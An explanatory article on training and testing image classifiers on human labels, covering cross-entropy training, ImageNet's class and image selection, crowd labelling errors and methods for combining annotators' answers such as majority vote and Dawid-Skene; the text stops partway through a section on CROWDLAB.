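# Training and Testing Image Classifiers on Human Labels

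## How an image classifier learns from labelled images

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of categories, called classes, such as cat, dog or ship. In one early use, programs that recognised handwritten digits helped the United States Postal Service automate letter sorting in the 1990s. Nobody has found a good way to write rules by hand that separate a cat from a dog in a photograph, so most classifiers are built by supervised learning. People gather images and record a class for each, called its label, and a training procedure then adjusts the program until its answers match the labels. The people who supply labels, called annotators, are crowd workers paid by the task, trained employees, or specialists such as pathologists.

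ImageNet is the best-known collection of labelled images and the basis of an annual competition that began in 2010. The version that researchers have used since 2012 has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images. Researchers have re-examined its labels more often than those of most other collections.

### From pixels to probabilities

A classifier receives a colour photograph as a block of whole numbers from 0 to 255. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a picture measuring 800 by 600 pixels. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the picture consists of 1.44 million numbers, all of which can change when the camera moves.

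The classifier turns an image's pixel values into one score per class. In the simplest design, it multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. Li and colleagues work through an example with a four-pixel image whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. For the class cat, the weights 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and the constant 1.1 give a score of −96.8. Dog, with its own weights, scores 437.9, the highest of the three classes, so the classifier labels the image "dog". A neural network stacks many layers of such sums, with a simple non-linear operation between layers. The network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012 had 60 million adjustable numbers, according to the organisers' own account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014).

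The last operation, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. Scores of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 become about 7, 2 and 1, and dividing by 10 gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The outputs are always positive and add up to 1, and the class with the highest score gets the highest probability. An ImageNet classifier produces 1,000 of these probabilities for every image, one for each class, and has no output for images that belong to none of the classes.

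### Three sets of images

Researchers divide their labelled images into three sets. They use the training set to fit the weights. They use the validation set to make choices that the fitting does not settle, such as the size of each adjustment to the weights. To do this, they train several versions and keep the one that does best on the validation set. They use the test set to get the final score, and Li and colleagues tell their students to use it only once, at the end.

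Researchers hold some images back from training because a classifier's success on the training images is weak evidence that it can label new ones. A program that stored every training image and copied the label of the closest match would label the whole training set correctly. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) compares two students preparing for an exam. One memorises the answers to past exams and scores 100% if the questions are repeated, but may be unable to answer new ones. The other looks for patterns and scores about 90% in either case. An examiner can tell whether a student has only memorised answers by asking new questions. Held-back images serve the same purpose for a classifier, but they measure its performance only on further images from the same source.

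ImageNet has 1,281,167 training, 50,000 validation and 100,000 test images. The organisers kept the test labels hidden, and researchers commonly use the public validation set as a test set instead. This practice is hard to reconcile with the rule that a test set should be run only once.

### One training step

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and ship, and the network outputs probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for one training image. Training needs a single number that measures how bad this output is, usually the cross-entropy loss. For an image with one label, this loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to that label. If the label is cat, the loss is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. If it is ship, the loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. The loss approaches zero as the label's probability approaches 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

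Next comes the gradient, which measures how much the loss would change with a small change in each score. The loss is the logarithm of the sum of the scores' exponentials, minus the score of the recorded class. Differentiating the first part gives the softmax probabilities, and differentiating the second subtracts 1 for the recorded class. The gradient for each score is therefore the predicted probability minus the label, where the label is 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the others.

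| Recorded label | Loss | Gradient on the cat score | Gradient on the dog score | Gradient on the ship score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.36 | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Ship | 2.30 | +0.7 | +0.2 | −0.9 |

Training moves against the gradient, so the score of the recorded class rises and the others fall. If one step changed each score by half its gradient, the label "cat" would raise the probability of cat from 0.70 to 0.75, and the label "ship" would raise the probability of ship from 0.10 to 0.19. In practice, training changes the weights, which in turn changes the scores. The lecture notes *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) show that in a single-layer classifier, the gradient on each weight is the prediction minus the label, multiplied by the input value. In a deeper network, the same difference passes back layer by layer. Each step averages over a small batch of images, perhaps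 64, and training usually runs through the whole set many times.

This calculation uses the recorded label, whether or not it is correct. If the photograph shows a cat and the annotator clicked "ship" by mistake, the bottom row of the table applies just as it would for a real ship. The wrong label pushes harder here than the right one, with 0.9 against 0.3 on the recorded class, because the network gave "ship" a lower probability than "cat". Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, point out that this emphasis on low-probability labels helps when the labels are correct, since those images are the difficult ones, but can lead the network to fit the mistakes when the labels are wrong.

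One could choose a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels, such as 1 minus the probability of the recorded class. The push on the recorded class would then be 0.21 for the label cat and 0.09 for the label ship. But a network is harder to train with this loss, even when nobody has tampered with the labels. Zhang and Sabuncu trained a network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, with a loss proportional to this one, and its best accuracy in 2,000 passes through the data was 38.29%. With cross-entropy, the network reached 39.92% after seven passes. Cross-entropy remains the common choice despite its sensitivity to wrong labels.

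### What training aims at

A single step follows a single label. Over many images the labels may conflict, and it is worth working out where the steps lead. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, a re-examination of ImageNet's validation images, describe two snakes, the sidewinder and the Saharan horned viper, that look nearly identical to anyone but an expert. Imagine 100 training photographs of sidewinders, so alike that the network gives the same output for all of them. Annotators have recorded "horned viper" for 60 and "sidewinder" for 40. If the network gives probability q to horned viper and 1 − q to sidewinder, its average loss is

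L(q) = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q).

The slope of this curve is −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), which is zero at q = 0.6. Since the curve bends upwards throughout, that point is the minimum. The same holds for any number of classes. The average of prediction minus label over images that share an output is the prediction minus the share of each label, which is zero only when the two are equal. The loss is therefore lowest when the network outputs the share of each label among the images it cannot tell apart.

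The minimum average loss in the example is 0.67. A network that assigned a probability of 0.99 to sidewinder, the animal actually in all 100 photographs, would have an average loss of 2.77, and further training would move it away from the correct answer.

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) generalise this result in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. If human judgements stand in for the true probabilities of the classes, the expected loss on new images is the cross-entropy between the distribution of human answers and the classifier's output. To measure such distributions, they collected about 51 judgements on each of 10,000 small images in ten classes, creating the CIFAR-10H dataset. Even a classifier that matched the human distribution exactly would have an average loss of 0.147 on these images, as *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* (2026) reports. This remaining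 loss comes from disagreement among the annotators, so training cannot remove it.

The derivation assumes that the network cannot tell the images apart. A large network often can, using incidental differences in background or lighting, and Zhang and Sabuncu note that such networks can memorise labels that experimenters assigned at random. In that case the network fits each image's own label, including any mistakes, instead of the shares. Either way, the network is trained to predict what annotators say about an image, which matches what is in the image only as far as the annotators are right.

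### Accuracy, and two kinds of labelling error

Researchers report a classifier's success as accuracy. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images whose label is the class to which the classifier assigns the highest probability. Top-5 accuracy is the share whose label is among the five most probable classes. The corresponding error is 100% minus the accuracy. The winner of the 2012 ImageNet competition had a top-5 error of 16.4%, and the runner-up had 26.2%.

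Top-5 accuracy, which counts a classifier as correct if any of its five guesses matches the label, is used because each image has only one label. Recording every object in more than a million images would have cost too much, so Russakovsky and colleagues gave each image a single label. A picture labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and a classifier can't tell from the picture which of the two the label names. With five guesses, it can name both. The competition's organisers found that top-5 and top-1 accuracy, which counts only the first guess, ranked the competitors in the same order, and they used only top-5 from 2012. Researchers have since returned to top-1, and Volkov and colleagues call top-1 accuracy on ImageNet's validation set the most widely reported figure in visual recognition. Both measures count matches with the recorded label and ignore how confident the classifier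 was.

Labelling errors can be random or systematic. A random error, such as a slip of the mouse, varies from one annotator or image to the next and tends to average out. If five people each have an independent one-in-five chance of getting a yes-or-no question wrong, their majority is wrong only about 6% of the time. A systematic error is one that most annotators make on the same kind of image, as non-experts might with the two snakes. Asking more of them doesn't remove the error and only makes the wrong answer look better established, so Volkov and colleagues regard majority voting as a remedy for random errors alone. The distinction also matters in training, because random errors normally leave the right class with the largest share of the labels, whereas systematic errors can give the wrong class the largest share.

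### Where people enter

Human judgement enters this process at five points.

1. People draw up the list of classes. In 2012 the ImageNet organisers replaced 90 of their 1,000 classes with breeds of dog, and every classifier trained on the new list had to learn the breeds.
2. People choose the images, by deciding where to search, what to search for and what to throw away.
3. Annotators supply the labels from which the classifier learns.
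4. Researchers make the adjustments: the design of the network, the size of each step, the moment to stop. Peterson and colleagues, for instance, tried four step sizes and kept the one that worked best. The usual guide is the score on the validation set, which is itself a measure of agreement with annotators.
5. Annotators also supply the answers used for scoring. For ImageNet the organisers gathered the validation and test images with the same procedure as the training images, so the answer key is open to the same kinds of mistake as the lessons.

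What an image shows, the label annotators gave it and the classifier's output are easy to confuse, but they can differ. One ImageNet validation image is labelled "pier", although Volkov and colleagues found that it shows a suspension bridge and a cliff. A classifier that outputs "suspension bridge" is therefore marked wrong even though it describes the picture correctly, and one that outputs "pier" is marked right. If the sidewinders in a test set had the same mixture of labels as the 100 training photographs above, a classifier that identified every one correctly would score 40% on them, and one that called them all horned vipers would score 60%. This raises the questions of what a high score establishes when people supply both the training and the test labels, and whether a classifier can be right where its annotators were wrong.

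## Choosing the classes and images and collecting the labels

ImageNet's organisers chose the classes, searched the web for images of each one, and then paid people to discard the images that did not fit. Because the search came first, the query fixed an image's label before any annotator saw it. Annotators could keep or discard a photograph found by searching for "pier", for example, but they could not relabel it "suspension bridge".

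### The list of classes

The classes come from WordNet, a database of English in which each entry stands for one meaning and lists the words that share it. "Is a" links join the entries into a hierarchy, in which a whippet is a dog and a dog is an animal. The full ImageNet collection has about 14 million pictures for 21,841 entries, but the competition needed a shorter list. In 2010 the organisers drew 1,000 entries at random and removed the obscure ones by hand. In 2011 competitors also had to mark where each object was, so the organisers replaced 321 entries, including some like "New Zealand beach" that are hard to draw a box around. They added the extra dog breeds in 2012, and the list has stayed the same since.

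Russakovsky and colleagues allowed no class that was an ancestor of another in WordNet, so "dog" and "whippet" could not both be on the list. They concluded that the classes do not overlap, which is true only if WordNet records every overlap. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) identifies 151 classes that are hard to distinguish. An elephant can also be a "tusker", a "space bar" is part of a "computer keyboard", and sea anemones usually appear together with anemone fish. "Laptop" and "notebook" once meant different machines, but people now use the words interchangeably. The predictions of OpenCLIP, a freely available model that matches images with descriptions, agreed with the recorded label for 73.5% of the validation images in these 151 classes and for 86.6% in the others.

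For other classes, the organisers collected images that don't match the definition. WordNet defines "sunglass" as a lens that focuses the sun's rays to start a fire, but the pictures in that class show sunglasses, which have a class of their own. WordNet defines a "tiger cat" as a cat with a striped coat, but the class contains striped house cats, small wild cats from Central and South America, and tigers. OpenCLIP classified 57% of the class's training images as tabby cats (another ImageNet class), 24% as tigers and only 7% as tiger cats. Kisel and colleagues accept the 24% as an estimate of the share of tigers in the class, although some of the disagreement with the labels must come from the model's mistakes.

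Dataset builders must also decide how specific the classes should be. More than a tenth of ImageNet's classes are breeds of dog, and one is for iPods. Luccioni and Rolnick reviewed the 269 classes of wild animals with the help of ecologists, and judged that 11.5% had no clear definition and 11.9% overlapped with other classes (*Bugs in the Data*, 2022). A coarser list avoids many of these problems but loses detail. For a separate competition in locating objects, ImageNet's organisers chose 200 mostly everyday categories that people can identify easily. They merged the species of bird into "bird", so a classifier trained on those labels cannot tell a user which species a bird is.

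### Finding candidate images

For each class, the organisers entered WordNet's words for it into several image search engines. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), which reviews ImageNet's categories for people, cites an estimate that only about one result in ten showed what the searcher had asked for. An engine returned at most about a thousand images per query, so one query might yield a hundred usable pictures, but the average class now has nearly 1,300 for training. To find more, the organisers added words from the parent entry to the queries, such as "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" for "whippet", and translated the queries into other languages, including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

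Searching by name helps find rare things. Someone who labelled randomly chosen photographs would go through a great many before finding a sidewinder, but the resulting collection would show each class as often, and in the same surroundings, as people photograph it. Images from the place where the classifier will be used, such as one hospital's scanner or one factory's camera, match the task most closely but may be of little use for any other. For the competition in locating objects, Russakovsky and colleagues compromised by searching for scenes. Queries such as "kitchenette" and "Australian zoo" returned cluttered photographs with several objects, which searches for a single object seldom return.

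The images returned by searching for a class name also depend on the search engine and on what people choose to post. A search for "beekeeper" returns people surrounded by bees, though beekeepers spend much of their time away from them. In ImageNet's validation set, 34 of the 50 images of planetariums show the same building in Buenos Aires. The organisers collected the validation and test images up to three years after the training images, and the same queries sometimes returned different things. The training images for "canoe" mostly show canoes, with some kayaks and other boats, but the validation images all show kayaks. A classifier must therefore label kayaks as canoes to be marked right on this class.

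The images are also geographically imbalanced. Yang and colleagues cite two earlier analyses, by Shankar and colleagues and by DeVries and colleagues, which found that most of the images come from Europe and the United States and that classifiers trained on them have difficulty with images from elsewhere. Translating the queries did not prevent this, and three of the four languages the organisers name are European. More careful labelling would not prevent it either, because annotators cannot add missing images, such as pictures of weddings in other countries.

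### The yes-or-no question

To clean up the search results, the organisers hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Workers saw the name of one class, its WordNet definition, a link to Wikipedia and a set of candidate images. The organisers asked them to pick every image that contained an object of that class, even if the scene was cluttered or little of the object was visible.

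The organisers varied the number of votes by class because some classes are harder than others. For each class, at least ten workers first voted on a random sample of the candidate images. The organisers used these votes to estimate how likely an image was to be a good example of the class, given its yes and no answers. Workers then voted on each remaining image until this likelihood passed a fixed threshold. An image might need five votes for the class "Burmese cat" but fewer for "cat".

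Checks of the labels found very different error rates. A new group of people confirmed 99.7% of the labels in 80 categories of mammals and vehicles from the full collection. The organisers checked 1,500 images from the competition's test set and found five errors. But Volkov and colleagues, who relabelled the validation set by a different procedure, estimated that about 12% of its labels were wrong.

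Much of this gap may come from the question the workers are asked. A worker who has never heard of the sidewinder will accept one as a horned viper, because the picture shows a snake with horns and nothing on the screen indicates that another kind of snake has them too. Suppose a search for "horned viper" returns 100 images, of which 50 show horned vipers, 10 show sidewinders and 40 show no snake at all. The workers reject the 40 and accept 90% of the images of each snake. The class then contains 45 horned vipers and 9 sidewinders, so one label in six is wrong.

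More generally, let a search return c correct images and w images of a look-alike, and let workers accept them at rates a and b. The share of wrong labels among the accepted images is

bw / (ac + bw).

If workers cannot tell the two classes apart, a equals b and the share becomes w / (c + w), which is the look-alike's share of the two classes' images in the search results. Collecting more votes does not remove this error, because it is systematic. For classes that look alike, the error rate depends on the search engine, and the workers only remove images that are obviously wrong. People who later check a label by comparing the picture with that one class name are likely to make the same mistake, which would explain how a collection could pass the organisers' checks and still contain many errors.

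The wording of the question adds to the problem. Yang and colleagues note that people tend to answer "yes" when asked whether an image contains a particular thing. The organisers also told workers to ignore other objects in the scene, so a photograph could enter the collection under the name of an object in its corner.

### Choosing from a short list

In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) measured how much labels depend on the question workers are asked. They took 10,000 validation images, ten from each class, and first asked the original yes-or-no question about many labels for each image instead of one. To choose these labels, they pooled the top five predictions from each of ten classifiers and added the ImageNet label, which gave about 14 labels per image. Nine crowd workers saw each grid of 48 images under a single class name and ticked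 the images that contained that class.

An image's selection frequency for a class is the share of workers who tick it when asked about that class. If seven out of nine workers say a photograph contains a Lhasa apso, its selection frequency for that class is 7/9, or about 0.78. An image has a separate selection frequency for each class workers are asked about, and these need not add up to 1. The same photograph could score 0.78 for Lhasa apso and 0.89 for Tibetan terrier.

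For nearly 40% of the images, workers ticked another label at least as often as the ImageNet label. Some of these images contain several objects, but workers often accepted several classes, sometimes as many as ten, even when they saw only one object.

New workers then saw each image with a short list of labels that had done well in the first round, usually about five. They chose one label for each object, guessing if they were unsure, and said which object was the main one. They settled on far fewer labels for the main object than the yes-or-no question had produced. Part of the drop occurred because each worker could give an object only one label. But nine workers could still have spread their choices over the whole list, and their choices varied much less than the first round would suggest. Tsipras and colleagues conclude that the form of the question, as well as the workers' lack of expertise,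 caused the confusion.

Workers choosing from the short list also found objects from at least two classes in 2,156 of the 10,000 images, although each image has only one ImageNet label. In 650 of these, most workers chose a main object other than the labeled one. This happened with images labeled "pickelhaube", a spiked helmet, which often show a whole military uniform. Over all the images, the workers' choice of main object agreed with the ImageNet label only about 80% of the time, even though that label was always on the list.

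The other 20% of the labels are not necessarily wrong. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, and workers who cannot tell them apart will disagree with a correct label as readily as with an incorrect one. Tsipras and colleagues also found pairs of classes that workers confused but classifiers separated well. They attribute this to the search engines having kept the two classes apart. If so, the labels contained information that the workers lacked, probably from whoever had named the photographs online. For other pairs, no classifier did much better than chance, most likely because the search had mixed the images and the workers could not separate them.

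The better question, which asks workers to choose an image's labels from a short list, costs more than the yes-or-no question. Tsipras and colleagues paid 20 cents for a grid of 48 images with the yes-or-no question and 8 cents for a single image with the short list. With nine workers per image, this comes to about 4 cents per image for the yes-or-no question and 72 cents for the short list. Labeling ImageNet's training set would cost about $50,000 with the yes-or-no question and over $900,000 with the short list. Someone also has to draw up the lists. Tsipras and colleagues used classifiers trained on ImageNet, which the people who built ImageNet did not have, and a class that none of the classifiers suggested could not appear on a list.

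Annotators can also name what they see in their own words, as they do in LabelMe, an earlier collection of photographs with several objects in each. This avoids suggesting an answer to them, and there is no list of options that could omit the right one. But one person will write "sofa" and another "couch", so someone has to match the words to classes afterwards. The names can also be too general to distinguish the classes, since most people would call both the horned viper and the sidewinder a snake.

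### Crowd workers, trained staff and experts

Improving the question does not make up for knowledge that annotators lack. More than a quarter of ImageNet's images show wild animals, but according to *Bugs in the Data*, the organisers consulted no wildlife experts. Kisel and colleagues asked an expert to relabel the 50 validation images in each of four classes from the weasel family.

| Class | Images with a correct label | Most common other finding |
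|---|---|---|
| Mink | 68% | Too unclear to identify (30%) |
| Weasel | 44% | Polecat (16%) |
| Polecat | 32% | Domestic ferret (40%) |
| Black-footed ferret | 2% | Domestic ferret (80%) |

Only one of the 50 images labeled "black-footed ferret" shows a black-footed ferret. WordNet's entry for the species also lists the plain word "ferret", so the image searches returned pet ferrets, and workers who saw "ferret" on the screen could reasonably accept them. An expert could have prevented this by correcting the list of names before the image search. There is no class for domestic ferrets, so even an annotator who recognized them would have had no correct class to assign.

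Even specialists may have trouble telling polecats from domestic ferrets, which interbreed. The expert also left many images of minks undecided because the animal was too far away or its distinguishing features were not visible. Still, Volkov and colleagues cite a 2015 study of bird photographs in which one expert's label was more accurate than the average of ten crowd labels. Experts are few and expensive, but this matters less if they label only the difficult classes.

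Some errors aren't caused by a lack of expertise. Almost anyone can tell a tiger from a house cat, yet workers let images of tigers into the class "tiger cat". Kisel and colleagues suggest that dataset builders consider annotators' motivation as well as their knowledge. Trained employees are a middle course between crowd workers and experts, because they can ask questions, receive corrections and learn the whole list of classes. The organisers of PASCAL VOC, an earlier competition, had their images labelled in-house, but they had only 20 classes and about 20,000 images.

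### How filtering changes the images

When annotators decide which images to keep, they also influence what a class looks like. Shirali and Hardt (2024), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, studied this by building a second version of ImageNet without having anyone look at the images. They started from LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million web images, each with its accompanying text. For each ImageNet class, they kept the images whose text contained one of WordNet's words for that class, which left 21 million images.

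A matching word can have the wrong meaning, as when "puma" refers to the brand rather than the cougar, which is common on the web. Shirali and Hardt therefore also required the text to be close in meaning to the class's name and definition. They measured closeness with CLIP, a model that turns texts and images into lists of numbers, with similar lists for related items. The similarity of two lists, treated as vectors, is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. They also dropped images that matched several classes, images that LAION had marked as unsuitable for work, and images in which the name of the class was written. The resulting dataset, LAIONet, has 822,000 images in 915 classes.

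In almost two-thirds of the classes, LAIONet's images were significantly less alike than ImageNet's, as measured by the CLIP similarity of pairs of images from the same class. Classifiers trained on ImageNet lost 5 to 12 percentage points of accuracy on LAIONet and did worst in the classes where LAIONet was more varied than ImageNet.

Shirali and Hardt trace the difference to what the person or program making the selection could see. ImageNet's workers saw the picture. If p(x) is the share of an image type x among all pictures of a class and s(x) is the chance that workers accept it, then its share among the accepted images is

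p(x)s(x) / S,

where S is the average chance of acceptance over the whole class. Suppose half the pictures of a class are standard views, which workers accept 90% of the time, and half are unusual ones, which they accept 30% of the time. The unusual ones then fall from 50% of the pictures to 25%. Selection by text works differently, because a caption such as "a puma at the zoo" reveals little about the pose or the lighting. Both kinds of picture pass at about the same rate, and the unusual ones remain near 50%.

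If this explanation is right, stricter workers should produce more uniform classes. ImageNetV2, a test set that other researchers built in 2019 by repeating ImageNet's procedure, provides a direct check because it has three versions, with average selection frequencies of 0.73, 0.85 and 0.93. In the 0.73 version, the images within a class are about as varied as in LAIONet. As the selection frequency rises, they become more alike and the set comes to resemble ImageNet.

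Shirali and Hardt also used the original captions of about a third of ImageNet's training images, which other researchers had recovered. Many captions fitted their class poorly, so those images could not have been chosen on text alone. For each caption, Shirali and Hardt took the LAION image with the most similar text. The new images were more varied than ImageNet's in almost 70% of the classes.

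Nobody checked LAIONet's labels, so some of the variety, and some of the lost accuracy, may come from images in the wrong class. Shirali and Hardt reply that CLIP's accuracy on the two sets differs by only 2 percentage points. This check is not independent, because CLIP had already helped to select the texts, though a second selection with a different language model gave similar results. The comparison between the three versions of ImageNetV2 is stronger evidence, because it does not depend on LAION's captions being accurate.

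A high threshold for agreement therefore removes mislabelled images, but also correctly labelled ones that are hard to recognise, such as a mink seen from behind in poor light. The remaining images include few of these hard cases, so a classifier trained and tested on them may handle such cases poorly without this lowering its test score much.

### Categories for people

Some categories are unsuitable for any form of labelling because a photograph cannot show whether they apply. The best-known examples are ImageNet's categories for people. The 1,000-class set has only three of them (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), but the full collection had 2,832, containing about 8% of its images. They came from WordNet along with the other nouns and included racial and sexual slurs. In 2009 ImageNet's creators removed the entries marked as offensive in WordNet, but many other offensive ones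 remained.

Critics objected to more than the slurs. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), a critical study of artificial intelligence, lists the questionable ways ImageNet's creators obtained the images, how the people in them were labelled, and the effects of training on the dataset. It calls ImageNet and similar collections "a pyrrhic victory for computer vision".

Yang and colleagues, whose group included several of ImageNet's creators, responded by reviewing all 2,832 categories. Twelve graduate students marked every category that was offensive in itself or could offend if applied to the wrong person, such as "orphan" or "Zen Buddhist". They marked 1,593 categories, with about 600,000 images, and the team announced that it would remove them all. Crowd workers then rated how easily they could picture each of the other 1,239, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). Only 158 averaged 4 or more, and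 "hobbyist" averaged 1.20. The team advised researchers not to train on the 1,081 categories that averaged below 4, and planned to mark them in the dataset but did not propose to delete them.

Workers had still confirmed images for these categories, partly because of the images the search engine returned. No one can reliably tell from a photograph that a person is Bahamian, but a search for "Bahamian" returns people in traditional Bahamian costume. Workers agree that these people look Bahamian, and a classifier trained on the images learns to recognise the costume.

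Test scores are a poor guide to whether photographs can illustrate a category. Yang and colleagues trained a network on 143 of the categories that the students had considered safe. It was right 63.8% of the time on the categories that people could picture easily and 53.0% of the time on the others, a modest difference. One of the others was "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, whom no photograph could show. The network still reached 89% on it, because many of the images showed ancient artefacts, which are easy to tell from photographs of people.

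The ratings are only a rough guide. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5.0, presumably because people can easily picture a daughter, though nothing in a photograph distinguishes a daughter from any other girl or woman. Workers also gave low scores to words they did not know, such as "cotter", a Scottish peasant, which scored 1.70 against 3.36 for "peasant". Yang and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as offensive is subjective and changes over time, and they planned to let users of the ImageNet website report further categories.

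### Writing the definitions during the work

For ReImageNet, their 2026 relabelling of ImageNet's validation set, Volkov and colleagues reversed much of the original procedure and trained seven annotators of their own. None was an expert in the difficult subjects, such as wildlife, but the group included geology specialists, dog enthusiasts and people who knew cars. Where possible, annotators labelled subjects they knew.

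The annotators worked on groups of related classes, so that a person labelling one snake would have the other snakes in mind. Volkov and colleagues formed 97 groups from classes with a common parent in WordNet and corrected many of them by hand. Half the groups had seven classes or fewer, and the largest, birds, had 59. Before labelling a group, annotators looked through the images of every class in it, read about the differences between the classes and wrote a working definition of each in a shared table. They renamed classes whose names did not fit the images. WordNet's "ear", for example, means the grain-bearing spike of a cereal plant, but nearly all the images in that class show corn.

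Annotators then drew a box around each object and gave it one or more labels. The software showed them 20 labels suggested by OpenCLIP, with example pictures, but they could choose others. They could also answer "not sure" or "none of the ImageNet classes", which the original workers could not. For difficult species they consulted iNaturalist, a website with photographs that experts have verified. The team traced one photograph that ImageNet had labelled as a Saharan horned viper to a wildlife biologist in Utah, and so identified the snake as a sidewinder.

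Volkov and colleagues had expected to write the rules before applying them, but the rules kept changing. At first, annotators had to label every object in an image. Some objects were only a few dozen pixels wide and recognisable only from their surroundings, and the labels came to depend on how long each person had searched. The team then limited the task to objects that a viewer notices immediately. Questions also came up in the group chat, such as whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror is a face. In response, the team added markings for imitations and reflections, and the annotators had to go back over finished images. To find inconsistencies, the team also gave several annotators the same images without telling them.

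A crowd worker who sees one grid and moves on cannot take part in this kind of revision, which is probably the strongest argument for a small permanent team. But all seven annotators had European backgrounds, and some classes, such as the abaya, a robe worn in parts of the Muslim world, were outside their experience. The suggestions on the screen may have influenced their answers, and a mistake about a class in the shared table affects every image of that class. The annotators also wrote the definitions to fit the validation images, so the definitions may fit the training images less well. For instance, a definition of "canoe" based on the validation set would describe a kayak.

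## Combining annotators' answers and training on them

Even trained annotators who are asked a well-worded question disagree about some images, so dataset builders have to turn several answers into something a network can train on. They usually keep the most common answer and discard the rest, but the discarded answers also contain information about how hard the image is and how reliable each annotator is.

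### Majority vote

*Minority Reports* (2025), a study of labelling cost and quality, describes a typical labelling platform. Annotators study written guidelines, practise on trial tasks and then answer multiple-choice questions, such as whether an object filmed from a car is a pedestrian. Several annotators answer each question, and the platform records the majority answer.

Suppose each annotator is right with probability q on a two-way question, and their errors are independent. A majority of three is right if all three are right, which has probability q³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3q²(1 − q). The total is

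3q² − 2q³.

If annotators are each right 80% of the time and make errors independently, a majority vote of three is right 89.6% of the time, and a majority vote of five is right 94.2% of the time. The first two extra votes therefore add 9.6 percentage points, and the next two add 4.6.

These gains depend on the errors being independent. If everyone labels the same 80% of the images correctly and makes the same mistakes on the rest, the majority is right 80% of the time, however many people vote. Most datasets probably fall between independent and identical errors. If annotators are right 95% of the time on half the images and 65% of the time on the other half, their average is still 80%, but a majority of three is right only 85.6% of the time. Dorner and Hardt (2024) point out in *Don't Label Twice* that uneven difficulty can only reduce the benefit of voting, as long as annotators do better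 than chance on every image.

Majority voting makes labels less accurate when most annotators are wrong. If 40% of annotators recognise a sidewinder and the rest call it a horned viper, a majority vote of three annotators is right 35% of the time, and a vote of five is right 32% of the time.

### Estimating each annotator's errors

A majority vote gives a careless annotator as much weight as a careful one. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each person's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. Dawid and Skene intended the method for medical records, but it is still common in crowdsourcing.

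The method describes each annotator by a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true class and a column for each possible answer. Each entry is the share of images in the row's class to which the annotator gives the column's answer.

1. Guess the true labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and work out each annotator's confusion matrix and how common each class is.
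3. For each image and each class, multiply the frequency of the class by the matrix entries for the answers the annotators gave. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1. These are the new probabilities of the true label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

Take a yes-or-no question on which both answers are equally likely beforehand. One annotator, who is right 90% of the time, says yes. Two others, who are right 60% of the time, say no. The 90% annotator is nine times as likely to say yes when the answer is yes as when it is no. Each of the others is only 0.4/0.6 times as likely to say no when the answer is yes. The odds in favour of yes are therefore

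9 × (0.4/0.6)² = 4,

or 4 to 1, and the method gives yes a probability of 80% even though the majority said no. It would take six of the weaker annotators to outweigh the stronger one.

An annotator's full confusion matrix contains more information than a single reliability figure. Suppose an annotator correctly labels 95% of horned vipers but only 30% of sidewinders, and mistakes the rest of each species for the other. If the two species are equally common, the odds that she is right are 0.30/0.05, or 6 to 1, when she answers "sidewinder", but only 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4 to 1, when she answers "horned viper", so her rarer answer is much stronger evidence.

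The method assumes that annotators' errors are independent once the true class is fixed. When two novices call every sidewinder a horned viper and an expert does not, the first guess is the novices' answer. Step 2 then counts the expert's correct answers as mistakes, and step 3 gives her less weight. Without true labels for at least some images, the calculation cannot distinguish an expert among novices from a poor annotator among good ones.

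Error rates estimated from few answers can also be too extreme. An annotator who has made no mistakes on ten images of a class gets an estimated error rate of zero for that class. Since step 3 multiplies the entries together, one unexpected answer from this annotator can rule out the class, whatever everyone else answered. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) calls such estimates implausible and avoids them by adding prior information, roughly equivalent to eight imaginary earlier answers per class with an accuracy of 60%. If the true classes were known, the annotator's estimated accuracy on the ten images would be (10 + 4.8)/(10 + 8), or 82%, instead of 100%. Other extensions share information between annotators or estimate how difficult each image is.

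### Adding the classifier's opinion

Dawid and Skene's method uses only the annotators' answers, not the images, so it can do little for an image with a single label, even if a thousand similar images have a different one. In *CROWDLAB*, Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller (2022) therefore count a trained classifier as an additional voter. They first train copies of the classifier on majority-vote labels, then take the prediction for each image from a copy that did not train on it.

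CROWDLAB then takes a weighted average of the classifier's probabilities and the annotators' answers. Each answer becomes a set of probabilities too. If annotators agree with the majority 90% of the time, the chosen class gets 0.9 and the other classes share the remaining 0.1. An annotator's weight is

1 − (rate of disagreement with other annotators) / (error rate of always giving the most common label).

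The classifier's weight is calculated the same way, using its own rate of disagreement with the majority, and is then multiplied by the square root of the average number of labels per image.

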